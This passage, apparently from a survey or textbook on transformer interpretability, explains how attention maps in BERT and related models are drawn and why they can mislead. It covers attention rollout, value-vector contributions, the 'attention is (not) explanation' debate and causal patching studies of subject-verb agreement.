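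### Heat maps, lines and grids

A heat map shows the weights in an attention map as colours, usually with darker cells for larger weights. This makes it easy to spot the diagonals and vertical stripes that Kovaleva and colleagues described. An attention map normally has one row for each token that takes information, but a figure may swap rows and columns. If the numbers are available, the reader can tell which layout was used by checking whether the rows or the columns sum to 1, because the weights for each token taking information must do so.

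*A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019) describes BertViz, an open-source program that draws the same weights as lines. It prints the sentence in two columns and connects each token on the left to the tokens on the right that it takes information from. A heavier line means a larger weight, and the colour identifies the head. Users can select one token to see only its lines.

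Lines make a single link, such as *are* to *keys*, easy to follow, but lines with small weights almost disappear. If one line has a weight of 0.40 and ten others have 0.06 each, the reader sees one link, although the ten faint lines add up to 0.60. In the line drawings by Clark and colleagues, some weights are so low that their lines are invisible.

BertViz can also show all the heads at once, in a grid with one row per layer and one column per head. Each head appears as a thumbnail that users can click to enlarge. The grid helps users find heads by shape. For example, when the input contains two sentences, heads that connect them produce a cross-hatched pattern. But the thumbnails are too small to show words, so a user could easily miss a head whose only notable feature is a link between *keys* and *are*. The published example of the grid shows only 24 of BERT-base's 144 heads.

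A fourth display shows how the numbers in a query and a key combine to produce a weight. Vig used it on a GPT-2 head whose weights fall as tokens get farther apart. The queries were nearly the same for every token except the first, so the weights seemed to depend mostly on position rather than on the words. None of these displays includes the value vectors, which Vig hoped to add later.

All of these drawings also show one input at a time. *AttentionViz* (2023) describes a tool that plots queries and keys in a shared space to show general trends in BERT and other models.

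### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

DeRose, Wang and Berger (2020), in *Attention Flows*, built a display for comparing BERT-base with a fine-tuned copy. It arranges the layers as rings, with the last layer's [CLS] token in the centre because the classifier reads its verdict there. The program works outwards from the centre:

1. Find every token on which [CLS] puts a weight above a threshold in at least one head of the last layer, and place these tokens on the next ring.
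2. For each of those tokens, find the tokens it draws on in the layer before.
3. Repeat this for the remaining layers.

Turquoise marks heads that pass the threshold only in the original model, purple marks heads that pass only in the fine-tuned model, and orange marks tokens and links that both share. Because the colours depend on a threshold the user sets, a small difference in weight can change the colour. At a threshold of 0.30, a weight that falls from 0.31 to 0.29 during fine-tuning would appear to belong only to the original model.

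DeRose and colleagues tried the tool on three tasks with pairs of sentences. One task was to decide whether two sentences meant the same thing. In their examples, the fine-tuned model attended to phrases that distinguished the sentences, while the original did not. They acknowledge that the tool compares models on only one input at a time and offers only a simple way to choose that input.

Three language-technology researchers and seven people recruited online gave feedback. Most found the comparison useful, though some had trouble with the controls. Their comments cover how easy the display is to use and what they saw in it, so they can't establish whether the displayed links affected the model's output.

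### How drawing choices change the picture

**Averaging heads.** Suppose one head puts 0.80 of the weight from *are* on *keys*, while each of the other eleven heads in the layer puts 0.03 on it. The average is about 0.09, which is what *keys* would get if every head spread its weight evenly over the eleven tokens, so averaging hides the one strong link. *Attention Flows* has the opposite bias, because a single head above the threshold is enough to create a link.

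Clark and colleagues merge a word's fragments by summing their columns and averaging their rows, which hides the links between fragments that might repair a misspelling. Suppose *kesy* is split into *ke* and *##sy*. If the attention weight from *##sy* is 0.70 to *ke* and 0.10 to itself, and the weight from *ke* is 0.10 to each fragment, then the merged weight from *kesy* to itself is 0.50. It would also be 0.50 in a head where each fragment gave 0.50 to itself and nothing to the other.

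**Hiding [SEP].** In one of their figures, Clark and colleagues leave out the lines to [SEP] for clarity and state this in the caption. Leaving out [SEP] can make a weak link look important, especially if the remaining weights are then rescaled to sum to 1. Here is an invented row for *are*:

| | [SEP] | *keys* | *cabinet* | Other eight tokens together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
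| Without [SEP], rescaled | – | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

**Rescaling colours.** Many programs give the darkest colour to the largest value in the picture. *Keys* in the second row of the table would then be as dark as [SEP] in the first. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) scales its heat maps of translated sentences this way and notes that each map has its own maximum. The same shade can therefore stand for different values in two maps, so the maps of the *are* and *is* sentences need a common scale to be compared.

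With 144 heads and 1,000 sentences, a researcher has 144,000 maps from which to choose an example, and some will look meaningful by chance. Clark and colleagues warn that their illustrations show relations that heads follow particularly well. Vig illustrates GPT-2 heads that seem to connect list items, verbs and the parts of acronyms, and reports similar patterns for other inputs. Those reports are more reassuring than a single picture, but they don't show how often the pattern fails.

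### Attention to [SEP]

The choice to hide [SEP] matters because [SEP] often gets more weight than all the words together. Clark and colleagues ran BERT-base on 1,000 Wikipedia passages, most 128 tokens long, with [SEP] after each of two paragraphs. In layers 6 to 10, over half of all attention went to [SEP]. If attention had been spread evenly, the two [SEP] tokens would have received about 1.6% of it. Heads in the early layers attended heavily to [CLS], and those in the last layers to full stops and commas. These shares may differ in a short input like the running example, which has eleven tokens and only one [SEP].

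[SEP] put more than 90% of its weight on itself and the other [SEP]. This is evidence against one possible explanation, that [SEP] gathers a summary of the passage for other tokens to read. If it did, the rows for [SEP] should spread their weight over the words.

Clark and colleagues therefore prefer the idea that attending to [SEP] is a "no-op" (no operation), a way of doing nothing. For example, in head 8-10, which links direct objects to their verbs, words other than nouns mostly attend to [SEP].

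To test this idea, they measured how sensitive BERT's predictions of hidden words were to each attention weight:

$$g_{ij} = \left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \alpha_{ij}}\right|$$

Here 𝓛 is again the loss, and α is the attention weight from token *i* to token *j*. A value near zero means that a small change in the weight would hardly affect the loss. For [SEP], the values became very small from layer 5 on, where attention to it also became high.

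This supports the no-op reading, but the test covers only small changes to one weight at a time. In a working head, any weight taken from [SEP] goes to other tokens. Moving 0.80 of a row's weight from [SEP] to the words could have a large effect, even if changing the weight on [SEP] alone has almost none.

Other models also have tokens that collect surplus attention, now often called attention sinks. Vig interprets attention to the first token in GPT-2 as probably "null attention". Most of the typo heads in Tsuji and colleagues' 2025 study also put a large weight on the first token. In left-to-right models like these, it is the only token that every position can attend to, which makes it a convenient place for surplus weight. In BERT, every position can attend to every token, so these results don't explain why its middle layers attend so heavily to [SEP].

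Attention sinks also complicate the 2026 experiment by Zhu and colleagues. The misspelled tokens received a 0.17 share of the attention in Llama 3.1, while an even spread might have given them about 0.30. But if the first token received 40% of all the weight, an even spread of the rest would give the misspelled tokens only 0.18. A low share of total attention therefore doesn't show that a model neglects misspelled words.

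### Weight multiplied by vector length

The no-op reading does not explain why a head can put most of its weight on [SEP] without filling its output with information from [SEP]. Kobayashi and colleagues found the explanation in the value vectors.

A head adds up the value vectors in proportion to the attention weights and multiplies the result by its part of the layer's output matrix, *W*<sup>O</sup>. Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each term and then adding, so the output can be rewritten with a separate term for each token:

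$$y_i = \left(\sum_{j=1}^{n}\alpha_{ij}v_j\right)W^O = \sum_{j=1}^{n}\alpha_{ij}\,f(x_j), \qquad f(x_j) = v_jW^O$$

Here *x* is the vector that enters the layer at token *j*, *v* is the value vector computed from it, and *f*(*x*) is the transformed value vector. The size of a token's contribution is the length of its term:

$$c_{ij} = \lVert \alpha_{ij} f(x_j)\rVert = \alpha_{ij}\,\lVert f(x_j)\rVert$$

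A picture of the attention weights shows only the first factor. In this invented example, the token with the larger weight contributes less than half as much as the other:

| *are* takes from | Attention weight | Length of transformed value vector | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| [SEP] | 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| *keys* | 0.15 | 6 | 0.90 |

The remaining 0.05 of the weight goes to other tokens. The line to [SEP] would be very dark and the line to *keys* faint.

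A twelvefold difference in length is possible in BERT but extreme. Kobayashi and colleagues measured the lengths in 992 Wikipedia passages and found that they ranged from 0.96 to 12.66 in the head with the greatest variation. Averaged over all heads, the standard deviation was only 22% of the mean, so a large difference in weight between two ordinary words usually means a difference in contribution too.

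[SEP], [CLS], full stops and commas had large weights but generally made small contributions. For [SEP], the rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69. Its vector tends to be short where its weight is large, so a head can put most of its weight on [SEP] and still get little from it. The correlation was −0.34 for [CLS], −0.25 for full stops and commas, and −0.06 for all other tokens.

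Vector lengths also depend on how common a token is. Kobayashi and colleagues ranked tokens from the most to the least frequent and found a correlation of 0.75 between rank and vector length, but only 0.06 between rank and attention weight. Rare tokens therefore tend to contribute more than you would expect from their weights. This could apply to fragments of misspelled words, although some fragments are common.

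Translation offers an independent check, because people can mark which German word corresponds to which English one. Kobayashi and colleagues tried to recover these pairs from a translation model's attention, and made fewer errors with the contributions than with the weights alone. The error rate was 25.0% rather than 29.8% at the best layer, and 60.4% rather than 68.5% on average across all layers. Most layers still recovered the pairs poorly, even with the contributions.

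Length ignores direction, which matters when a researcher combines heads. If one head adds +2 to an entry of a vector and another adds −2, each contribution has a length of 2, but together they change nothing. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore add up the vectors from all the heads before measuring the length:

$$c_{ij}^{\text{layer}} = \left\lVert \sum_{h=1}^{12}\alpha_{ij}^{h} f^{h}(x_j)\right\rVert$$

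Even this number doesn't show what the vector contains. Whether it is long or short, the vector from *keys* may or may not carry the information that the noun is plural, which is needed to make the verb agree.

An alternative called effective attention removes the part of the weights that can't affect the head's output. For short inputs it is identical to the ordinary weights, so it would make no difference to the running example.

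### Why a late position no longer stands for its word

The attention heads aren't the only route to the next layer, because the residual connection also carries each token's earlier vector forward. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, extended the calculation to this connection and the normalization that follows it. They divided each token's new vector into a part from other tokens and a part from its own earlier vector, and compared the lengths:

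$$r_i = \frac{\lVert \tilde{x}_{i \leftarrow \text{others}}\rVert}{\lVert \tilde{x}_{i \leftarrow \text{others}}\rVert + \lVert \tilde{x}_{i \leftarrow i}\rVert}$$

The ratio *r* is 0 if the token takes nothing from the other tokens and 1 if it takes everything from them. The table shows how the average *r* in BERT-base varies with what the calculation includes.

| Included in the calculation | Average share from other tokens |
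|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1% |
| Attention weights and value vectors | 85.2% |
| Attention weights, value vectors and residual connection | 22.3% |
| All of these and normalization | 18.8% |

In an ordinary heat map, a token appears to take nearly all of its new content from other tokens. When the whole step is included, most of that content comes from the token's own earlier vector. Kobayashi and colleagues think this may explain why researchers can often disable a head's learned pattern with little effect.

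The share taken from the context varied from 1.3% to 61.3% and was higher in the earlier layers. In the middle and later layers, it was higher for mask tokens, at 19% to 30%, presumably because BERT needs the context to predict the hidden word. In BERT-base, common words took a larger share from the context than rare ones, but most smaller versions of BERT didn't show this pattern.

A small change in each layer adds up over twelve layers. If every layer kept 81% of a token's own vector and took the rest from elsewhere, about 19% (0.81⁸) would come directly from the original word after eight layers. The real proportion will differ, because vector lengths don't combine as simply as percentages and the feed-forward layers also change the vectors.

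The word labels on a map of layer 9 can mislead because the vector at each word's position may already contain information from other words. For instance, a head that attends to *are* may pick up the subject's number, if an early layer copied it there from *keys*.

The label still has some meaning. In an earlier study cited by Kobayashi and colleagues, Brunner and colleagues could predict the original token well from the vector at its position, especially in the lower layers. But even when the word *keys* can be predicted from a vector, the vector may also contain other information, and a head attending to it may not be using the information about *keys*.

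### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed a way to trace attention back to the original words. Their method, called attention rollout, multiplies the attention maps of successive layers:

$$A_l = 0.5\,W_l + 0.5\,I, \qquad \tilde{A}_l = A_l\,\tilde{A}_{l-1}, \qquad \tilde{A}_1 = A_1$$

*W* is the average of the attention maps in layer *l*. The identity matrix *I*, in which each token attends only to itself, represents the residual connection. The product *Ã* estimates how much each original token contributes to each position in layer *l* along all paths.

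An invented model has two layers and reads three tokens, [CLS], *keys* and *is*. In the first layer, *is* puts 0.80 of its weight on *keys*, while [CLS] and *keys* each put 0.80 on themselves. Every other weight is 0.10. In the second layer, [CLS] puts 0.80 on *is*.

| [CLS] takes from | [CLS] | *keys* | *is* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights, second layer | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Second layer with residual connection | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
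| Rollout to the original tokens | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.25 |

In the second layer's map, *is* looks eight times as important as *keys*. Rollout gives them almost equal scores, because much of what [CLS] receives from *is* came from *keys*. The path from *keys* through *is* to [CLS] contributes 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16 of the 0.23 that rollout gives *keys*.

Rollout assumes that the residual connection carries exactly half the weight and that all heads in a layer count equally, and it ignores the value vectors, normalization and feed-forward layers. When Kobayashi and colleagues applied the equal split to BERT-base, other tokens contributed 48.6% on average, whereas they estimated 18.8% with their own method. Rollout therefore mixes the tokens much faster than BERT seems to.

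Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats attention weights as the capacities of pipes. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, so two links of 0.40 in a row carry 0.40 instead of 0.16. Attention flow then finds the largest total flow between a position in a late layer and an input token. This takes much more computing time than rollout.

They tested both methods on subject–verb agreement, with inputs such as *the key to the cabinets*, which stop just before the verb. The model was a small six-layer Transformer trained to predict whether the verb should be singular or plural. They replaced one word at a time in each sentence with an "unknown" token, measured the effect on the prediction, and compared these effects with the attention from [CLS]. They also compared the attention with gradients, which measure how sensitive the prediction is to each input vector.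 The table gives the average rank correlations for the last layer, along with results for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, fine-tuned on film reviews.

| Model and comparison | Attention weights | Rollout | Attention flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement model, replacing words | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Agreement model, gradients | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| DistilBERT, gradients | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

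Rollout clearly helped in the small agreement model, but in DistilBERT all three correlations were close to zero. The agreement model's first-layer attention weights correlated at 0.69 with the effects of replacing words, almost as well as the full rollout. In the first layer, each position still holds only its own word, so the labels on the map are accurate.

In one sentence that the agreement model classified correctly, both methods gave relatively high weights to the subject *article* and the distracting noun *systems*. A reader couldn't tell from that picture which noun had determined the answer. Abnar and Zuidema advise caution because of the many simplifications.

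*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) also criticizes these tests for comparing the methods only with ordinary attention weights, and for taking their measures of importance from the networks themselves instead of an independent benchmark. The paper proposes a method that combines attention with gradients and gives a separate result for each possible classification.

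### Including the rest of the network

Later methods replace rollout's assumptions with calculations from the model's own vectors. *DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) describes two intermediate methods, GlobEnc and ALTI, both from 2022. They use the vectors to measure each token's contribution to a layer, accounting for the residual connection and normalization, and then combine the layers by rollout. They leave out the feed-forward layers and the final classifier.

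The feed-forward layers are hard to include because their activation function is nonlinear, so applying it to a sum generally gives a different result from applying it to each part and adding the results. Suppose one unit receives +3 from *keys* and −2 from *cabinet*. BERT's activation function turns the total of 1 into about 0.84. DecompX divides this between the two words by multiplying both parts by the same factor, here 0.84, which gives 2.52 and −1.68. These add up to the right total, but other divisions would too, and no single one is correct.

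Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, use a different rule to draw attention maps that include the feed-forward layers. These layers don't move information between tokens, but they can strengthen one token's contribution to the mixture at a position and weaken another's. In BERT-base, the maps changed most in layer 3 and layers 9 to 11.

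Some of the strengthened links were between fragments of the same word, and BERT would need such links to repair *kesy*. Kobayashi and colleagues found this by sorting the 50 most strengthened pairs of tokens in each layer into categories by hand. The text came from Wikipedia, so most of the fragments were probably from correctly spelled words.

The residual connection and normalization that follow the feed-forward layer cancel much of its effect. In most layers, the vector from the residual connection is more than twice as long as the feed-forward output, and the normalization shrinks the entries that the feed-forward layer changed most. A picture that includes the feed-forward layer but leaves out these two steps would therefore exaggerate its influence.

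DecompX also combines the layers differently from rollout. Rollout reduces each contribution to one positive number before passing it on, so opposite contributions cannot cancel. DecompX keeps a separate vector for each original token at every position and sends all of them through the following layers. At the end, it applies the classifier to the vectors at [CLS], which gives each token one number per verdict, positive if the token supports the verdict and negative if it counts against it. The numbers for each verdict add up to the model's score for that verdict.

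Modarressi and colleagues tested the methods on a BERT-base model fine-tuned to classify film reviews. They masked the words each method ranked as most important and measured the classifier's accuracy, averaged over different proportions of masked words. Lower accuracy means that the method found words the classification depended on.

| Method | Value vectors | Residual connection | Feed-forward layers | Classifier | Accuracy after masking |
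|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | No | Fixed at half | No | No | – |
| GlobEnc | Yes | Yes | No | No | 67.1% |
| ALTI | Yes | Yes | No | No | 57.7% |
| DecompX | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 40.8% |

Leaving out the classifier hurt DecompX more than leaving out the feed-forward layers. A map that stops before the classifier can show which tokens contributed to the vector at [CLS] but not whether they pushed the verdict towards "acceptable" or "unacceptable". Modarressi and colleagues didn't test acceptability, so it is unknown how well DecompX would identify the source of a verdict on an agreement error or a misspelling.

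### Reading a map of the misspelled sentence

Suppose the tokenizer splits *kesy* into *ke* and *##sy*, so that *The kesy to the cabinet are on the table* has twelve tokens. A researcher publishes a heat map of one head in layer 9, with a dark column at *##sy*. In the [CLS] row, the weight on that fragment is 0.40.

The map shows that, in this head and this sentence, the [CLS] position gave 40% of its attention to the *##sy* position, five times the 8% that an even spread would have given. Working out how much information the head collected there also requires the length of the transformed value vector. Because the map comes from layer 9, and earlier layers mix information between positions, this information may have originated in *ke*, *are* or another token.

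The map doesn't show that the head responds to misspellings. The head might attend just as strongly to *keys* in the correct sentence because *keys* is the subject, or it might respond to any word with more than one token. To separate these explanations, a researcher would also need maps of the correct sentence and of a version with *keys* cut in two, as in Tsuji and colleagues' split dataset, all on the same colour scale. If the column were darker only for the misspelling, in many sentences with different words, the head would be worth testing further.

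The layer determines which rows of the map can affect the verdict. In layer 12, only the [CLS] row can, because the classifier uses no other position. A dark cell in the row for *are* would have no effect, even if the link looked sensible. In layer 9, any row could still matter, because the three remaining layers can carry its information to [CLS].

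## Whether attention explains the verdict

An attention map that links *keys* to *is* seems to explain why a classifier rejects *The keys to the cabinet is on the table*, because a linguist would point to the same two words. The explanation is plausible, meaning that it makes sense to people. It is faithful only if it describes what produced the model's output.

An explanation can be faithful or plausible without being both. Suppose a classifier wrongly accepts the sentence because *cabinet is* looks fine on its own. A map that highlighted *cabinet* would be faithful, though it would look like a mistake. Highlighting *keys* instead would look sensible but misrepresent why the classifier accepted the sentence. Serrano and Smith (2019) point out in *Is Attention Interpretable?* that even an incorrect verdict can have a faithful explanation.

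People use attention maps to support three claims, which need different evidence.

| Claim about a map | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| It shows where a head reads from | The attention weights |
| It contains information about acceptability | A classifier that predicts the label from the map, tested on new sentences |
| It shows why the model gave its verdict | An intervention that changes what the map shows and thereby changes the verdict |

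The weights show which positions a head draws on, although in later layers those positions hold mixtures of several words. The graph classifiers trained on CoLA support the claim that attention maps contain information about acceptability. But good predictions don't establish a faithful explanation, and AlMarri says researchers must assess accuracy and faithfulness separately. Researchers have disputed since 2019 whether attention explains a model's verdict.

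### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied recurrent networks, which read a text word by word, updating a vector at each word. Their main model read each text in both directions. A single attention layer then gave each position one weight, and the classifier received the weighted sum of the vectors. The tasks included rating film reviews, telling hockey messages from baseball messages, and recognizing diabetes in hospital discharge notes.

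If the weights show which words matter, they should rank the words in roughly the same order as other measures of importance. Jain and Wallace used two such measures. One was the gradient, which shows how sensitive the prediction is to each word. The other, called leave-one-out, was the change in the prediction when they deleted the word. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ:

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

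*C* is the number of word pairs that are in the same order in both rankings, and *D* is the number in opposite orders. The table gives averages, with a range where the two classes differed. The averaging network is a simpler model that processes each word separately before the attention layer.

| Task | Weights and gradients, recurrent network | Weights and leave-one-out, recurrent network | Weights and gradients, averaging network |
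|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Short film reviews | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| Hockey or baseball | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |

A τ of 0.37 means that the rankings put about 68% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. For the averaging network, the figure is more than 80%. Jain and Wallace suspect that the recurrent network causes the difference, because its vector at each position can contain information from the whole text, while the heat map shows only one word there.

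Gradients and deletions are imperfect measures too, and a long review contains many irrelevant words whose ranking is mostly noise. But that noise should also have weakened the agreement between gradients and deletions. Deletions agreed with gradients better than with attention, by more than 0.2 on average.

Jain and Wallace then kept the trained network fixed and changed only the weights. In one test, they shuffled the weights among the words 100 times. In another, they searched for weights α′ as different as possible from the original α that kept the prediction *ŷ* almost the same:

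$$\max_{\alpha'} \; \text{JSD}(\alpha', \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\hat{y}(\alpha') - \hat{y}(\alpha)| \leq 0.01$$

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which here runs from 0 to about 0.69. For many texts in every dataset, the search found weights very different from the original ones. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted *waste* and the alternative weights highlighted *was*, but the predicted probability that the review was positive was 0.01 with either set. Shuffling the weights for that review typically changed the probability by only 0.006.

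Suppose, for example, that after the network has read the review, the vector at *waste* and the vector at *was* would each lower the score by 4 if it had all the attention weight. Giving 0.9 of the weight to *waste* and 0.1 to *was* would then lower the score by 4, and so would swapping the two weights, even though the heat maps would look very different.

Medical notes that the network classified as showing diabetes were an exception. Changing the attention weights for these notes did change the prediction, probably because only a few words identify the disease.

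### Removing the items with the most weight

Serrano and Smith tested a weaker claim, that the weights correctly rank the vectors entering the attention layer, regardless of which words those vectors came from. Some of their networks attended to words and others to whole sentences. They set an item's weight to zero and rescaled the rest to sum to 1, because the classifier would otherwise receive a shorter vector than any it had received in training. In the earlier example with weights of 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08, removing *keys* would leave 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21.

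Removing the sentence with the most attention weight usually changed the output more than removing a random one. But neither removal changed the verdict in 84% to 90% of documents, depending on the dataset. A document may contain several sentences that are each enough to produce the verdict, so Serrano and Smith also removed items one after another until the verdict changed. With a good ranking, the verdict should change after few removals.

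They compared the orders given by the weights and by gradients. In ten of the 16 models that mixed information between words, the gradient order needed fewer removals for more than half of the documents. In all 16, it needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. In models that didn't mix information, the weights did about as well as gradients or better. Both studies therefore found attention more informative when each position still held information only from its own word.

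### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but objected to the alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each text, without using the part of the network that computes attention weights, so they had not shown that any trained network would produce such weights. The search was also easy, since a film review has 179 words on average and there are many ways to combine 179 vectors into the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter added that a prediction can have more than one correct explanation, so finding a second one doesn't refute the first.

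They proposed four tests, again on recurrent networks with one attention layer. The simplest makes all attention weights equal. If the score barely drops, the task doesn't need attention and can't settle the dispute. On news topics, the F1 score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so they excluded that dataset. On diabetes, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

Another test retrains the network from different random starting values to measure how much the attention weights vary by chance. They varied a lot for notes on patients without diabetes, which makes the large changes that Jain and Wallace found for those notes less surprising.

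The most direct answer to Jain and Wallace was to train a second network *a* to imitate the predictions of the original network *b* while using different weights:

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

The first term is the difference between the predictions, and the second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the weights. A larger λ pushes the weights further apart. On long film reviews, one such network scored 0.905, against 0.902 for the original, although the average divergence between their weights was 0.615 out of a possible 0.69. On diabetes, the same λ lowered the score to 0.690. Training can therefore produce networks with different attention weights, but on some tasks they are less accurate. Researchers can also train models so that their attention maps understate how much they rely on certain tokens.

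The remaining test transfers the weights to a simple network that processes each word separately. If the weights mark useful words, they should help that network too.

| Weights given to the simple network | F1, film reviews | F1, diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.863 | 0.404 |
| Weights it learned itself | 0.888 | 0.699 |
| Weights from the original recurrent network | 0.905 | 0.753 |
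| Weights from the imitating network | 0.700 | 0.503 |

The original weights helped most and the imitator's weights were much worse, although the two were equal on a fourth task, classifying types of anaemia. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that trained attention captures something real about which words matter. However, this is evidence about the task, because weights can mark words that are useful for recognizing diabetes even if the network that produced them relied on other information. Wiegreffe and Pinter also advise caution to anyone looking for a single faithful explanation of a prediction.

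### From one attention layer to 144 heads

None of these results comes from BERT. Serrano and Smith say that models with several heads, or with tokens that attend to one another, could behave differently. In the recurrent networks, the weighted sum went straight to the classifier. In BERT, only the [CLS] rows of the last layer feed the classifier in a similar way, and even there the residual connection and the feed-forward layer also affect the result. Because of these further steps, Rogers and colleagues warn that the pattern in one head shows only part of the computation.

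The concern about mixed positions does carry over to BERT, since its layers also mix information from different words. In the nearest equivalent to Jain and Wallace's correlations, Abnar and Zuidema found that raw attention in DistilBERT hardly correlated with gradients (0.09).

The finding that very different weights give the same prediction applies less clearly to BERT. In a recurrent network, changing the weights affects one sum, but in BERT, changing them in layer 3 alters the vectors from which layer 4 computes its weights, and the effects can build up or cancel. Kovaleva and colleagues made the weights within single heads equal with little loss in performance. This shows that many heads' patterns can be replaced individually, but not that all 144 can be replaced at once.

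Later work has not settled the dispute. *Attention, please!* (2021), a survey of attention models, describes experiments in which Vashishth and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks and found that attention weights were interpretable and correlated with other measures of importance. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists proposed fixes, such as training attention to be sparse or accounting for the length of the vectors. It also cites Bastings and Filippova, who ask why researchers worry about the faithfulness of attention when other methods already measure the importance of words.

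*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) observes that both sides of the 2019 dispute rely mainly on experiments. There are also formal arguments against attention as an explanation, but Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, contend that these arguments are incorrect. They compute "efficient attention", the part of an attention map that affects the output, and report that it has a causal role in tasks that depend on context. Even if they are right, their result supports a processed version of the map, not the raw heat map that most papers print.

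### Three ways to intervene

The simplest intervention is to change the input. If a classifier rejects *The keys to the cabinet is on the table* but accepts the same sentence with *are*, the verb made the difference, though this doesn't show which heads were involved. Deleting words is less informative. Removing *keys*, for example, leaves *The to the cabinet is on the table*, which has a new error.

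Ablation changes the model instead, but the experiments on choosing heads showed that backup heads can hide the effect of removing a head, and that setting a head's output to zero can cause unrelated damage.

Patching combines the two approaches. The researcher runs the model on two sentences that differ in one respect, saves one head's output from the first sentence (the donor), and inserts it while the model processes the second (the recipient). The rest of the computation runs normally. If the verdict moves towards the donor's, the head carries information that affects it. The inserted output is also one the head actually produces, unlike a row of zeros.

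### Causal studies of agreement

Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, applied patching to GPT-2 and two other language models, Transformer-XL and XLNet. They gave each model the beginning of a sentence and calculated the ratio *y* between the probability of the wrong verb form and that of the right one. They then measured how much *y* changed when one component *z* took the value it would have had if the subject had the opposite number:

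$$\text{indirect effect}(z) = \frac{y \text{ with } z \text{ from the other sentence}}{y} - 1$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ratio of *is* to *are* after *The keys to the cabinet* is 0.02. Patching in one head from *The key to the cabinet* raises the ratio to 0.03, an indirect effect of 0.5. Changing the subject in the input instead raises it to 50, a total effect of 2,499. The head would account for almost none of the change. In GPT-2, the total effects were between about 1,000 and 5,000 when the subject stood right before the verb.

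For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, the indirect effects were positive about as often as negative and nearly cancelled out. Finlayson and colleagues think they may be noise. Switching heads off gave more consistent results, and one head in the first layer stood out. That head always focused on the second word of the sentence, and another always focused on the fifth. In *The keys to the cabinet*, the second word is *keys* and the fifth is *cabinet*. Both heads follow position, but in this sentence a map from either would seem to show that the head follows grammar.

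The results for neurons were clearer. When the subject stood next to the verb, the effects in GPT-2 grew towards the top layers. When anything came between them, even one adverb, the effects peaked in the first layer and again in the upper middle layers. Transformer-XL behaved similarly, but XLNet showed a single pattern for both kinds of sentence. An experiment on short sentences like *they are* may therefore reveal little about how a model handles *The keys to the cabinet are*.

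The strongest causal evidence about BERT itself concerns its vectors. Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, worked with uncased BERT-base in three steps:

1. Train a simple classifier to tell from the subject's vector whether the subject is singular or plural. Its weights define a direction *b* in the space of vectors. Remove that direction and repeat, until there are eight.
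2. Change the sentence's vectors in one layer so that they point to the opposite number along those directions.
3. Hide the verb and check whether BERT gives *is* or *are* the higher probability.

The second step uses the formula

$$\tilde{h} = h - \beta \sum_{j=1}^{8} \lambda_j b_j$$

where λ is the vector's coordinate along each direction. A β of 1 erases the number and 2 turns it into its mirror image. Hao and Linzen got the largest effects with 5, which pushes the vector further still.

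They used sentences like *The author that the teachers admire is happy*. Before the change, BERT chose the correct verb 91.7% of the time. After they altered the vectors at every position in layer 8, it chose the wrong verb 84.6% of the time. Destroying the information would only have lowered accuracy to about 50%, so BERT must have treated the altered vectors as having the opposite grammatical number. Altering these directions at words other than nouns and verbs did not harm BERT's predictions of those words.

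When the subject was the only clue to the verb's number, changing only the subject's vector in any layer up to the sixth reversed nearly all the answers. In layer 12, the information was at the position of the hidden verb, and changing it there cut accuracy to 7.6%. Since only attention moves information between positions, heads after layer 6 must have carried the number to the verb. This narrows down which heads matter to agreement but doesn't identify them.

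Changing the subject's vector had no effect on BERT's choice, however, when the sentence had a second clue to the subject's number. In *The author that admires the teachers is happy*, the verb *admires* also shows that the subject is singular. A map of this sentence could show a strong link between *is* and *author* even though BERT's choice doesn't depend on it.

Hao and Linzen found similar results in the 25 MultiBERTs, so their method may carry over between copies of BERT better than identifying heads by number does. But their artificial sentences all follow similar templates, and BERT had to predict a hidden verb. A classifier classifying *The keys to the cabinet is on the table* has the verb in its input from the start and could compare it with the subject in other layers.

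*Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021), an earlier study of six sizes of BERT, altered the models' information about whether a word is inside a relative clause. According to Hao and Linzen, this changed agreement accuracy by at most 35 percentage points.

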